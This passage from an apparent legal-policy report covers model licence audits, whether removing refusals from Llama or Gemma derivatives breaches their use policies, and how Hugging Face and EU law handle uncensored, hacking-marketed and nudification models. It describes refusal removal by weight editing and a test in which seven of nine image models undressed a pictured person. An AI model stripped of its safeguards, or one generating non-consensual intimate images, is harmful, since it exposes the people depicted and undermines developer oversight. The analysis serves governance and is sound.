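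The second audit, from early 2026, is about permissive-washing, which means labelling something as free to use without supplying the documents the licence requires. Jewitt and colleagues selected 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had permissive labels. They used a licence scanner to look for the full licence text and a copyright notice in each repository. Of the 4,077 models, 95.8% lacked the licence text and 3.2% had both the text and the notice. Of the applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both.

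A publisher who passes on someone else's work without the licence text breaches a condition of the licence. But a developer who labels their own model "MIT" evidently wants people to reuse it, and would have a weak case against someone who relied on the label. The next person to redistribute the model can add the standard text in a minute. A missing copyright notice is harder to fix, because only the original developer can say whose name belongs in it.

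The third audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), studied licence laundering, in which rights and duties disappear or change as people pass work along. It followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among the chains with three known licences, permissive terms survived to the application 95.1% of the time, while every type of licence with stronger duties survived less than 7% of the time. For example, the code-writing model StarCoder has a licence that restricts its use, but of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 had dropped that type of licence.

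Like the drift audit, this one tracks labels, not legal status. It also counts the label "other" as unknown, although Hugging Face tells uploaders to enter "other" for a custom licence. Alder-Clinic's carefully written card would therefore count as having no known licence. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the number of unknowns.

Most of the changes from one known licence to another happened between the dataset and the model, where the law is least settled. It isn't clear that a model trained on share-alike text has to carry the share-alike licence. In the United States, the training may count as fair use, which needs no permission, and Jewitt and colleagues note in the permissive-washing audit that recent cases have had different outcomes. A publisher should record the dataset licences and look carefully at any that ban commercial use, but can't treat them like a parent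 model's licence.

The laundering audit also suggests that clarifying the rights to a few datasets would help more people than asking thousands of hobbyists to correct their model cards. The top 10% of datasets with no licence accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on unlicensed data was then given a definite licence label. One of these datasets is ImageNet-1K, an image collection used by 243 of the models. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare any training data, so the audit can't show how the others compare.

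### Does removing refusals break the licence?

Publishing an uncensored derivative may break the parent model's licence even if nobody misuses the derivative. Llama 4's licence, for example, makes Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* binding. The policy forbids people to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", to unlock "functionality disabled by Meta", or to help others do either.

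On the broad reading, refusals are a safety measure, so editing the weights to suppress them is a breach. Publishing the edited model is a second breach, because it helps others use a model without its safety measures. A novelist who did this to get dialogue for a murderer would still be in breach.

The policy can also be read more narrowly. It lists things that people may not use Llama 4 to do, and this item is under the heading "Violate the law or others' rights". Someone who retrains Llama is changing the model, not using it to attack a safety measure, and the licence expressly allows modifications. The broad reading is also awkward for professional adaptations. If Alder had Meta's policy, the nurses would be in breach for deliberately removing refusals about drug doses, even though their readers are clinicians.

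The broad reading still fits the words better. "Functionality disabled by Meta" almost certainly refers to Meta's own products, so the clause seems to protect the restrictions in Llama itself. Someone who deliberately removes every refusal from Llama 4 is therefore probably in breach, but a fine-tuner who weakens refusals by accident isn't, because the clause says "intentionally". Derivatives of older Llama models come under earlier policies, which need to be checked separately.

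Adapting a model to another language is safer, because Meta lets developers fine-tune Llama for languages the model doesn't officially support if they follow the licence and the use policy. Developers may therefore make a German or Thai derivative, but they get no special permission to remove refusals that the community finds unsuitable.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". A filter usually means a separate program that screens requests or answers, so it is doubtful whether the term covers refusals trained into the weights. The same clause forbids people to "intentionally drive" the model to act against the policy, so what the model does after an edit matters more than the edit itself. A Gemma derivative that writes violent fiction might comply, while one that gives instructions for making illegal drugs would not. The policy also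 says that nobody may "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes, which is hard to reconcile with publishing a fully uncensored version for everyone.

| Parent's licence | Removing refusals on purpose | Using the result to write malware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Probably a breach | A breach |
| Gemma terms | Unclear; depends on what the derivative is meant to do | A breach |
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | No breach | No breach of the licence, though it may be a crime |

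The last row covers a growing share of models. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models they examined had permissive licences. Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer are licensed under Apache 2.0, which doesn't limit use, so an uncensored derivative of either model doesn't breach the licence.

### Can anyone enforce the terms?

To enforce a licence, a developer can rely on copyright or contract. Copyright applies to everyone, including people who never saw the licence, because copying a protected work without permission is generally an infringement, whereas a contract applies only to people who agreed to it. The difference matters most for people far down a chain of distribution, who may have downloaded a copy of a copy without agreeing to the licence.

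It is doubtful that copyright protects weights at all. Chae and colleagues note that courts accept copyright in program code. But copyright requires a human author, they add, and a training program sets a model's weights. They cite the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, who called restrictions in AI terms of use a "mirage" in a 2025 article. A developer could reply that people chose the data, the design and the training settings. No precedent settles the question.

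If weights have no copyright, a developer such as Meta loses its best argument against strangers who ignore its licence. Jewitt and colleagues warn in the permissive-washing audit that using a model without its licence text may leave people under default copyright, where only the author may use or share the work. That warning is weaker if nobody owns a copyright in the weights, because default copyright would not apply to them. The code and documentation in the repository can still be under copyright, since people normally wrote them.

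The owners of training data have a stronger position. Jewitt and colleagues give the example of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under an MIT label. The label was false and gave nobody any rights to the books. The Danish Rights Alliance forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023. In a US case against Anthropic, a court held that training on books was fair use but that obtaining and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. These disputes were over copies of the books, so they don't show that everyone who fine-tunes a model trained on such data is liable.

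Meta and Google can also rely on contract law. Both licences state that anyone who uses or distributes the model agrees to the terms, and Meta's also mentions clicking "I Accept". Someone who clicked has clearly agreed, but someone who downloads a relabelled derivative from a stranger may not have seen any terms. Chae and colleagues, citing a 2014 case against the bookseller Barnes & Noble, report that US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure that users notice them.

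Licence drift therefore misleads people and may also make the original terms harder to enforce. The first person who replaces Meta's licence with "Apache 2.0" probably breaks a contract, but everyone who relies on the new label has a better argument that they never entered one. Google tries to prevent this by requiring each publisher to include Google's use restrictions in an agreement with the next recipient, but this chain of contracts fails as soon as one publisher leaves them out.

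Use policies are weaker still if the developer also grants a permissive licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy in the model cards. Chae and colleagues argue that the policy can't add restrictions to Apache 2.0, because section 2 grants broad rights and section 4 already lists the conditions for redistributing the work. The licence will often override the policy. Since Qwen has so many derivatives, many fine-tuners probably inherit no binding use restrictions from their base model.

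Chae and colleagues group Gemma's policy with Qwen's, as a separate document that accompanies a standard licence. This is mistaken for models before Gemma 4, because Google's own terms incorporate the policy, just as Meta's licence incorporates Meta's policy.

Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 for models. It would cover rights other than copyright, state whether people may train other models on the output, and attach a use policy. This would remove the contradiction between licence and policy, but the licence would no longer count as open source, because the Open Source Initiative's rules don't allow a licence to exclude fields of use. Google and Meta have moved the other way with Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. They give up a legal tool that was hard to use, but developers building on the models get terms they already understand.

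People also disagree about whether companies should write these rules at all. Chae and colleagues cite the researcher Kevin Klyman, who argues that restrictions on conduct are justified only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on helping to make chemical weapons easily meets this standard, but a ban on removing any "safety measure" meets it less easily, because it could also cover refusals to discuss political criticism or doses that a nurse needs to know.

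Even a valid term is of little use if the developer can't find the person who broke it. Meta's and Google's terms both allow the developer to end the licence, after which the person has to stop using the model and delete it. That may persuade an identifiable company with a legal department to comply. But the company behind Alder can't send a notice to the uploader of Alder-Blunt or see who is running copies at home. Chae and colleagues accept that developers usually can't monitor later use, and they rely partly on hosting platforms, which can remove a model without identifying its maker.

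## Applying the hosting platform's rules

A model hub can remove a derivative under its own rules, without waiting for a court to rule on a licence. Those rules apply even if the parent model's licence sets no limits on use. On Hugging Face, the content policy is part of the terms of service, so an uploader who breaks it breaches a contract, according to *Content Policy Incorporated into Terms of Service* by ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives and analyses platforms' rules.

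### What Hugging Face bans

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent the core value, both for what users see and for how models represent people. The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, it bans all sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, disclosing other people's private information and infringing intellectual property.

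Two further bans matter for uncensored language models. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and another on content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can also act against content outside its listed categories if developments in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. This lets the company respond quickly, but uploaders can't know in advance what content it will act against.

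None of these rules bans removing refusals. Alder-Blunt, which gives short and overconfident answers, would not break any of them, nor would a model that always takes one side in a border dispute. The host's rules cover a few serious harms and leave most changes to a model's values to the people who make and adopt it.

One clause comes closer to a rule against full uncensoring. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a duty to take "appropriate steps", before uploading anything, to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Someone who removes every refusal from a language model increases that risk, so it is hard to see how they could meet the duty. But it is unclear who has to comply, because ConductAtlas' summary applies the clause to all users, while its index of provisions labels it as a rule for Australian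 users.

An uploader can sensibly follow the clause in either case. The maker of an image model can check the training data for sexual images and for pictures of children before training. The maker of a text model can keep the parent's refusals on these two subjects while removing others, then test that the model still refuses to write extremist propaganda. Nobody should test a model by trying to produce child abuse images, because making them is a crime in many countries, even for testing.

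### From a report to an appeal

A visitor can report a model to Hugging Face from the menu on the repository's page by picking a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and adding a description. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Reports about a comment go to the company's moderation team instead.

Public reports can help adopters. The firm behind the pharmacy's chat window, for example, could read complaints about Alder-Mix before installing it. But a woman who publicly reports a model that produces nude images of her would draw attention to it, and the uploader would see her complaint, so she would do better to send the company a private notice. ConductAtlas notes that reports also count as content under the policy, so the company can moderate abusive ones.

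Copyright complaints follow a more formal procedure. The copyright owner sends a takedown notice, and the uploader can answer with a counter-notification. If the counter-notification meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face informs the owner, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action. US law requires a counter-notification to give the uploader's name and address, so the anonymous uploader of Alder-Blunt would have to give up anonymity to contest a notice. Hugging Face also publishes the takedown notices it receives.

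If Hugging Face finds a breach, it can remove the content or disable access to it, and suspend or close the account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the legal team. Under EU law, they can then go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, and ConductAtlas quotes a commitment from Hugging Face to take part in good faith. However, ConductAtlas points out that the policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for answering a complaint. A business that loads a model straight from the hub could lose access to it without warning, so it should keep its own copy with the file hashes and the licence.

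### Measures short of removal

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the tensions in each case. Hugging Face lists four options for a model that the community flags as high risk: showing it less prominently in feeds and the list of trending models, asking the uploader to make it private, gating it, or disabling access.

The mildest label is the "not for all audiences" tag. Anyone can propose it by editing the model card, but the uploader has to accept the edit. Visitors then have to click "View Content" in a pop-up to continue. The pop-up warns people who open the page by accident, but it doesn't check their age or stop a download.

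Visitors must accept conditions before they can download a gated model's files. The nurses' association could gate Alder-Clinic and ask each visitor to confirm that they are a clinician. That would remind honest users of the model's purpose, but people who aren't clinicians could still confirm that they are. A re-packager who passes the gate can also publish an ungated quantized copy.

Disabling downloads stops new people from getting the file from that page. It can be a better choice than deleting the repository, because the model card and discussion can stay up. People who already downloaded the model can then find out what was wrong with it, and the model tree still links its derivatives to it. If the page itself contains private information or sexual images, the host has to remove those as well.

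### Stated purpose, capability and actual use

The ban on intrusion tools depends on what someone "designed" a model to do, but a reviewer can't determine that purpose from the weights. A host can judge a derivative by what its maker says it is for, by what it can do, or by what people do with it. The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an uncensored derivative that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered several other models marketed as unrestricted or uncensored, including one made from the same base model. Other accounts still offered models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

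Judging models by their stated purpose explains part of this. The removed model's marketing fitted the ban on tools for gaining unauthorised access, while a label such as "unrestricted" advertises only fewer refusals. It doesn't explain why other models marketed for attacks stayed up. Perhaps nobody had reported them, or the company accepted that they were for security professionals, who have the owner's permission to attack a system and look for weaknesses. That work is usually called "offensive security", so the phrase alone doesn't show that a maker intended the model for crime.

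The uploader could also change the stated purpose within minutes by publishing the same weights under a vaguer name. A host that judges a model only by its stated purpose therefore penalises makers who describe their models honestly, even though a truthful model card is what adopters most need.

Capability can't explain the October decision either. The removed model and the other model built from the same base probably have similar skills, since both had lost refusals and neither had to relearn programming. A strict capability test would treat them alike. It might also flag the base model, which anyone can uncensor with a freely available tool, and many ordinary coding models. The host would then have to remove software that many people use lawfully, or set a threshold and test thousands of models against it. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that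 uncensored models were "certainly problematic", and Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the editing method, said he felt torn.

Hugging Face can't see what people do with a model after they download it, so it can't judge models by their actual use. That would be the fairest test, because it would separate penetration testers from criminals. Stokel-Walker reports no attack that used the removed model or that would distinguish it from those that stayed. A host that waited for such evidence would usually act too late, after the file had spread.

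A platform should judge a downloadable model by its purpose, using all the available evidence and not just the name. Working attacks in the training data, instructions for avoiding detection, and a maker who helps users break into other people's systems are all stronger evidence of purpose than the word "cyber". Capability should decide a case on its own only if a model has almost no lawful use, such as an adapter that produces pornographic images of one named woman without her consent.

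### How GitHub and Civitai draw the line

GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, takes roughly this approach for three harms. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. Reviewers look at how a maker has configured and marketed a project, what its documentation and links contain, and what support its maintainers give. The rule does not mention hacking tools, so it would not have settled the October case. Users can contest GitHub's decisions, including decisions not to act, under its *Appeal and Reinstatement*.

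Civitai, a hub mainly for image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. To apply the rule, its reviewers only have to check whether a model depicts a real person, which is much simpler than working out what the model is for.

| Platform | Relevant rule | What decides a case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No sexual content without consent; no content designed for unauthorised access | Consent for images, design for cyber tools | "Designed" is hard to establish from weights |
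| GitHub | No projects for making child abuse material, extremist propaganda or non-consensual sexual media | The project in context | Reviewers need time and judgment |
| Civitai | No models of real people | Whose likeness the model produces | Also removes harmless portraits and satire |

Civitai's rule followed pressure from the companies that handle its card payments. *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, from the technology news site 404 Media, reports that Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed their models. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban had given people a reason to make copies and moved the files to a hub with different rules.

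The ban still has some effect, because a model is harder to find after it leaves the site where its users gather, and some models never reappear. But a hub that plans a ban should remove the files when it announces the rule, or at least restrict downloads to the original uploader. Hubs could also share the hashes of removed files to catch exact copies, and compare weights to catch altered ones.

### How consistently Hugging Face has acted

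Hugging Face faced an early test in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open-weight language model on posts from a notoriously abusive board on the forum 4chan. He published the model, GPT-4chan, on the hub and used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the board. After a public argument on the model's page, Hugging Face disabled access to it.

This case was easier than most because anyone could see how the maker had used the model. The model's capability alone was an argument for keeping it available, since researchers who build filters for abusive posts can use a model that writes them. Those researchers could have applied for gated access. But general access would have let anyone repeat the experiment on a forum whose members had not agreed to it.

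In 2023, Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese president Xi Jinping singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder removed one of them himself. He explained that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the separate software the maker had used, and that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. Both reasons seem to apply equally to similar models of Joe Biden, then the US president, which stayed online.

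China was blocking Hugging Face at the time, and the company had called this "regrettable". The timing is a reason to suspect that it was trying to please the Chinese government, but not proof, since someone may simply have reported the Xi models and not the Biden ones. A host that acts mainly on complaints will reproduce the complainers' priorities even if its staff are impartial. It can reduce this by searching for similar models whenever it removes one, and by publishing its reason for the removal.

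The platform also enforces its policy on sexual images unevenly, even though that policy is much clearer. In 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of models made explicitly to generate pornographic images of female celebrities. A reviewer who read only file names would have missed one video model, which had a neutral name but was in a directory with many others clearly intended for pornography.

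The company removed some of the tools after that investigation and a similar one by 404 Media. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that one account had more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of people in and around politics. Their file names showed they were for use with a model known mainly for pornography, and none had an age gate. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still appeared to exist, though without some or all of their models. Hugging Face did not reply to Transformer before publication.

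These reports show that models in plain breach of the policy remained available after public reporting about similar ones. Unlike the October cyber models, these don't involve a difficult judgment about purpose, so the company should be able to find many of them with more staff or better searches. The reports can't show what share of reported models the company removes, because journalists look for models that are still online and would miss any that were removed promptly.

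### Tools that run on the host's computers

Hugging Face also offers Spaces, web pages where people can run a model without installing it. The model runs on Hugging Face's computers, so the company has more control over a Space than over a downloaded file. It can screen requests, check the results or switch the page off.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, collected on 25 June 2026. A language model looked for moderation in the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

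According to the report, the researchers also tested the models behind nine of the most prominent image-editing Spaces, although some news reports describe this as a test of the Spaces themselves. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress her, and seven did so. Nine models are too few to estimate how all image models behave, but these are among the ones visitors are most likely to encounter.

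To measure demand, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and always returned an error. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A Google Gemma model classified 73% of them as sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. That makes about 655 requests, or 61% of the total. About 53 targeted a minor.

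Bouchaud and Semenzin are too confident in calling the 73% a lower bound on the grounds that they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual content. A user who gets an error may reword the request and try again, which would count as another submission, and people refused by other services may look for a free tool with no filter. The researchers checked only a sample of the classifications by hand, and they don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. Even with a sizeable error, the experiment shows that harmful use of general image editors is common enough to plan for.

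The findings on missing filters concern Spaces, the tools Hugging Face hosts, not downloads. Hugging Face has much less excuse for leaving safety to each creator on Spaces. Paul Bouchaud told IBTimes UK (*Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*) that the company had no platform-level safeguards. AI Forensics recommends that it filter requests and screen the images that Spaces generate. Such filters will sometimes block a medical illustration or a consenting adult's picture, so creators need a way to ask for an exception.

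AI Forensics sent Hugging Face the findings before publication and included some of the company's feedback. Hugging Face did not answer WIRED about its moderation, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). On 29 July, Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Le Club des Juristes' *Hugging Face : la Haute-commissaire à l’enfance saisit la Commission européenne*.

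### What the law requires of a host

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for material that its users store, provided the host doesn't know that the material is illegal. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or disable access. The procedure is called notice and action:

1. Anyone can send the host an electronic notice that says where the material is and why it is illegal.
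2. The notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.
3. The host decides what to do and tells the person who sent the notice.
4. If it restricts the material, it gives the uploader a statement of reasons, which the uploader can challenge.

The Act doesn't require hosts to search everything they store for illegal material.

This procedure works better for a stolen book or an abusive photograph than for a set of weights. A notice that Alder-Mix gives dangerous doses would probably not show that the file itself is illegal, and EU law has no general ban on publishing a model that rarely refuses. Most complaints about uncensored derivatives therefore depend on the host's policy, which the Act requires the host to enforce diligently, objectively and proportionately. If a host removes one model but keeps similar ones, the uploader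 can raise that in a complaint, although the inconsistency doesn't make the removed model acceptable.

US law gives hosts more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. The main exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual property, which is why copyright complaints have their own procedure. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers an image that a Space produces on Hugging Face's computers, since no user uploaded it.

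Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms that carry users' content to remove an intimate image published without consent, including an AI-generated one, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This duty does not extend to the model that made the image. When Transformer published its investigation in June 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had an express ban in force on distributing such tools.

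These rules determine when the host must act, but not whether it should also compensate a victim if nobody can trace the maker.

### The bans on intimate-image tools

The EU has gone further with a ban in its AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It prohibits placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them.

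Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. A provider, roughly the person or company that supplies a system, breaks the ban if producing the material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if the system meets all of these conditions:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or functions.
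- A user can get it without significant technical changes.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material.

The law thus considers purpose, capability and use together. As the law is worded, an image editor can break the ban even if its page never mentions nudity, because it may be enough that the editor complies with a plain request and has no filter. This description fits the seven models in the AI Forensics test if someone offers them through a Space without safeguards, although AI Forensics draws no legal conclusions. The exception for adequate safeguards gives the creator of a Space a practical way to comply.

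The ban is harder to apply to downloadable weights because it covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The uploader of an adapter could argue that it is only a component. A regulator could reply that an adapter for undressing one named woman has no other purpose, and that users can load it into a standard program in minutes. It is also unclear whether a host that runs other people's Spaces is a provider, or only their creators are. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so there may soon be clearer answers.

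*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) presented the AI Forensics report as an argument that a ban on apps would miss tools further upstream. The ban's final wording partly addresses this objection for Spaces, since a web page can be an AI system even if nobody calls it an app. The objection is stronger for weights, particularly those of general image models that other people later turn into undressing tools.

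Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €700,000. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban.

On the day the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes began to apply, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Hugging Face was not on that list. Enforcement started unevenly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites a Politico report.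 Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments.

In June 2026, it was already illegal in the United Kingdom to create or share non-consensual sexual images. A ban on distributing tools for making them had passed into law but had not yet taken effect, Transformer reported. Anyone who publishes or hosts such a tool for UK users should check whether the ban is now in force. Even if it is not, Hugging Face's policy already prohibits non-consensual sexual content.

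### What Nvidia's purchase has changed

The purchase has brought no documented change to Hugging Face's rules or their enforcement. Nvidia agreed to the deal in September 2026, and by 21 October ConductAtlas had recorded no new version of the content policy. Nothing links the October removal to the agreement that preceded it. Many uncensored models were still available in November, when Stokel-Walker wrote that the purchase had made the question of enforcement more pressing.

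The purchase creates a conflict of interest, because Nvidia would own the site that handles complaints about its models and would decide how prominently competitors' models appear there. Published reasons and access to outside dispute bodies would matter more under such an owner, because they would let uploaders check whether the hub treats its owner's models like everyone else's.

The purchase could also raise the maximum fine Hugging Face faces for failing to act. In June, according to Transformer, its chief executive announced that its annual revenue rate had passed $100 million. Seven per cent of that is $7 million, well below the AI Act's €35 million figure. If a regulator found Hugging Face itself in breach and counted Nvidia's worldwide turnover, the maximum would be far higher.

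## Finding the legal duties of a known modifier

A hub can remove a file without knowing who made it, but most legal duties fall on a particular person or company. When we know who fine-tuned a model, merged it or edited its weights, that modifier's duties depend mainly on where people use the modified model, how large the change was and what the modified model is for.

The EU's AI Act regulates models separately from the systems that companies build with them, and places most duties on the provider of each. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who develops a general-purpose model and uploads it to a hub is its provider, and the hub is not. If several organisations make a model together, their coordinator is usually the provider. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³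 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

### The one-third threshold

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission says the modification must significantly change the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As an indicator, it uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

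Developers often estimate training compute with this formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes during training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. If Alder, from the invented chain, is this size, the figures for other changes are even smaller.

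| Change to Alder | Operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000 times |
| Fine-tuning on the nurses' 12,000 questions and answers, at 500 tokens each, three times over | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ | About 280,000 times |
| Editing out refusals after measuring the model's reaction to 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 300 million times |
| Averaging two fine-tunes | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 10 trillion times |

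The last two changes involve no training, so their training compute is arguably zero. For a fine-tune that updates every weight, N is the same in both calculations and cancels out. The fine-tuner therefore crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which in this example means more than 5 trillion.

A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. If the parent is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The lower threshold is stricter for the 8-billion-parameter model, but a fine-tuner would still have to train on about 700 billion tokens to exceed it.

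There is no good evidence that the Commission revised these figures in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, gives two dates for the guidelines, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. But the Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025, and as of May 2026 it listed no newer edition. The law firm probably got the year wrong, since the compute threshold it describes is the 2025 one.

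The guidelines are also not binding. They set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Why the test measures compute

The Commission wanted a test that modifiers could apply themselves. Most can estimate their compute from the size of the model and the amount of data, but judging how much a model's capabilities have changed takes extensive testing. A relative threshold also treats small and large models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

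The test also suits the duties it triggers. Two of these concern copyright and training data, and a modifier who crosses the threshold has probably used a lot of data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the high threshold means most people who fine-tune a model don't take on a provider's duties. With millions of repositories on Hugging Face, a much lower threshold would create more providers, many of them volunteers, than any authority could supervise.

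The test can miss a complete change of values, because such a change can take far less compute than the threshold. Editing out Alder's refusals, as in the table, takes about as much computation as running the model on the text of a short novel. A company could use far more compute teaching the model another programming language without changing a single refusal. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and compute is an even worse proxy for values.

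Small changes can also add up. Suppose three people fine-tune a model in turn, and each uses 20% of the original compute. Together they use 60%, but on the most natural reading of the guidelines, none of them becomes a provider.

The Commission could argue that the wording of its broader test still covers some of these modifiers. Removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk might significantly change that risk, even if it takes little compute, and the one-third figure is only "an indicative criterion". A modifier could reply that the FAQ presents the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider. The modifier has the better case for now, but someone who uncensors one of the most capable open-weight models can't be sure of winning.

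The guidelines may leave more of this risk with the original provider. One reason the Commission gives for holding modifiers responsible for large changes is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how those changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should consider smaller changes it can foresee, such as the removal of refusals, which is among the most predictable.

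A better rule would keep the compute threshold for full provider status. It would also require anyone who deliberately changes a model's refusals to describe the change and publish a short before-and-after test. Requiring this for every change to a model's viewpoint would be riskier, because officials would have to decide which political answers count as changed.

The AI Act already takes refusals into account in one area, its ban on tools for making non-consensual intimate images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, lists "refusal training" among the safeguards a provider can use. Someone who removes this safeguard from an image system without adding another, and offers the result to the public, could break the ban, and no compute threshold would exempt them.

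### What a model provider owes

A modifier who does cross the threshold takes on the duties of a provider, but only for the modification. There are five main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

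If the nurses' association crossed the threshold with Alder-Clinic, it would have to document its own training and summarise its own data, but not reconstruct the company's work on Alder. If the parent were a model with systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified version was one too. The modifier would then have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

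These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries.

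Article 53(2) of the Act exempts providers of open-source models from the first two duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider can't make money from it. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Providers that qualify still have the duties on copyright and training summaries, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

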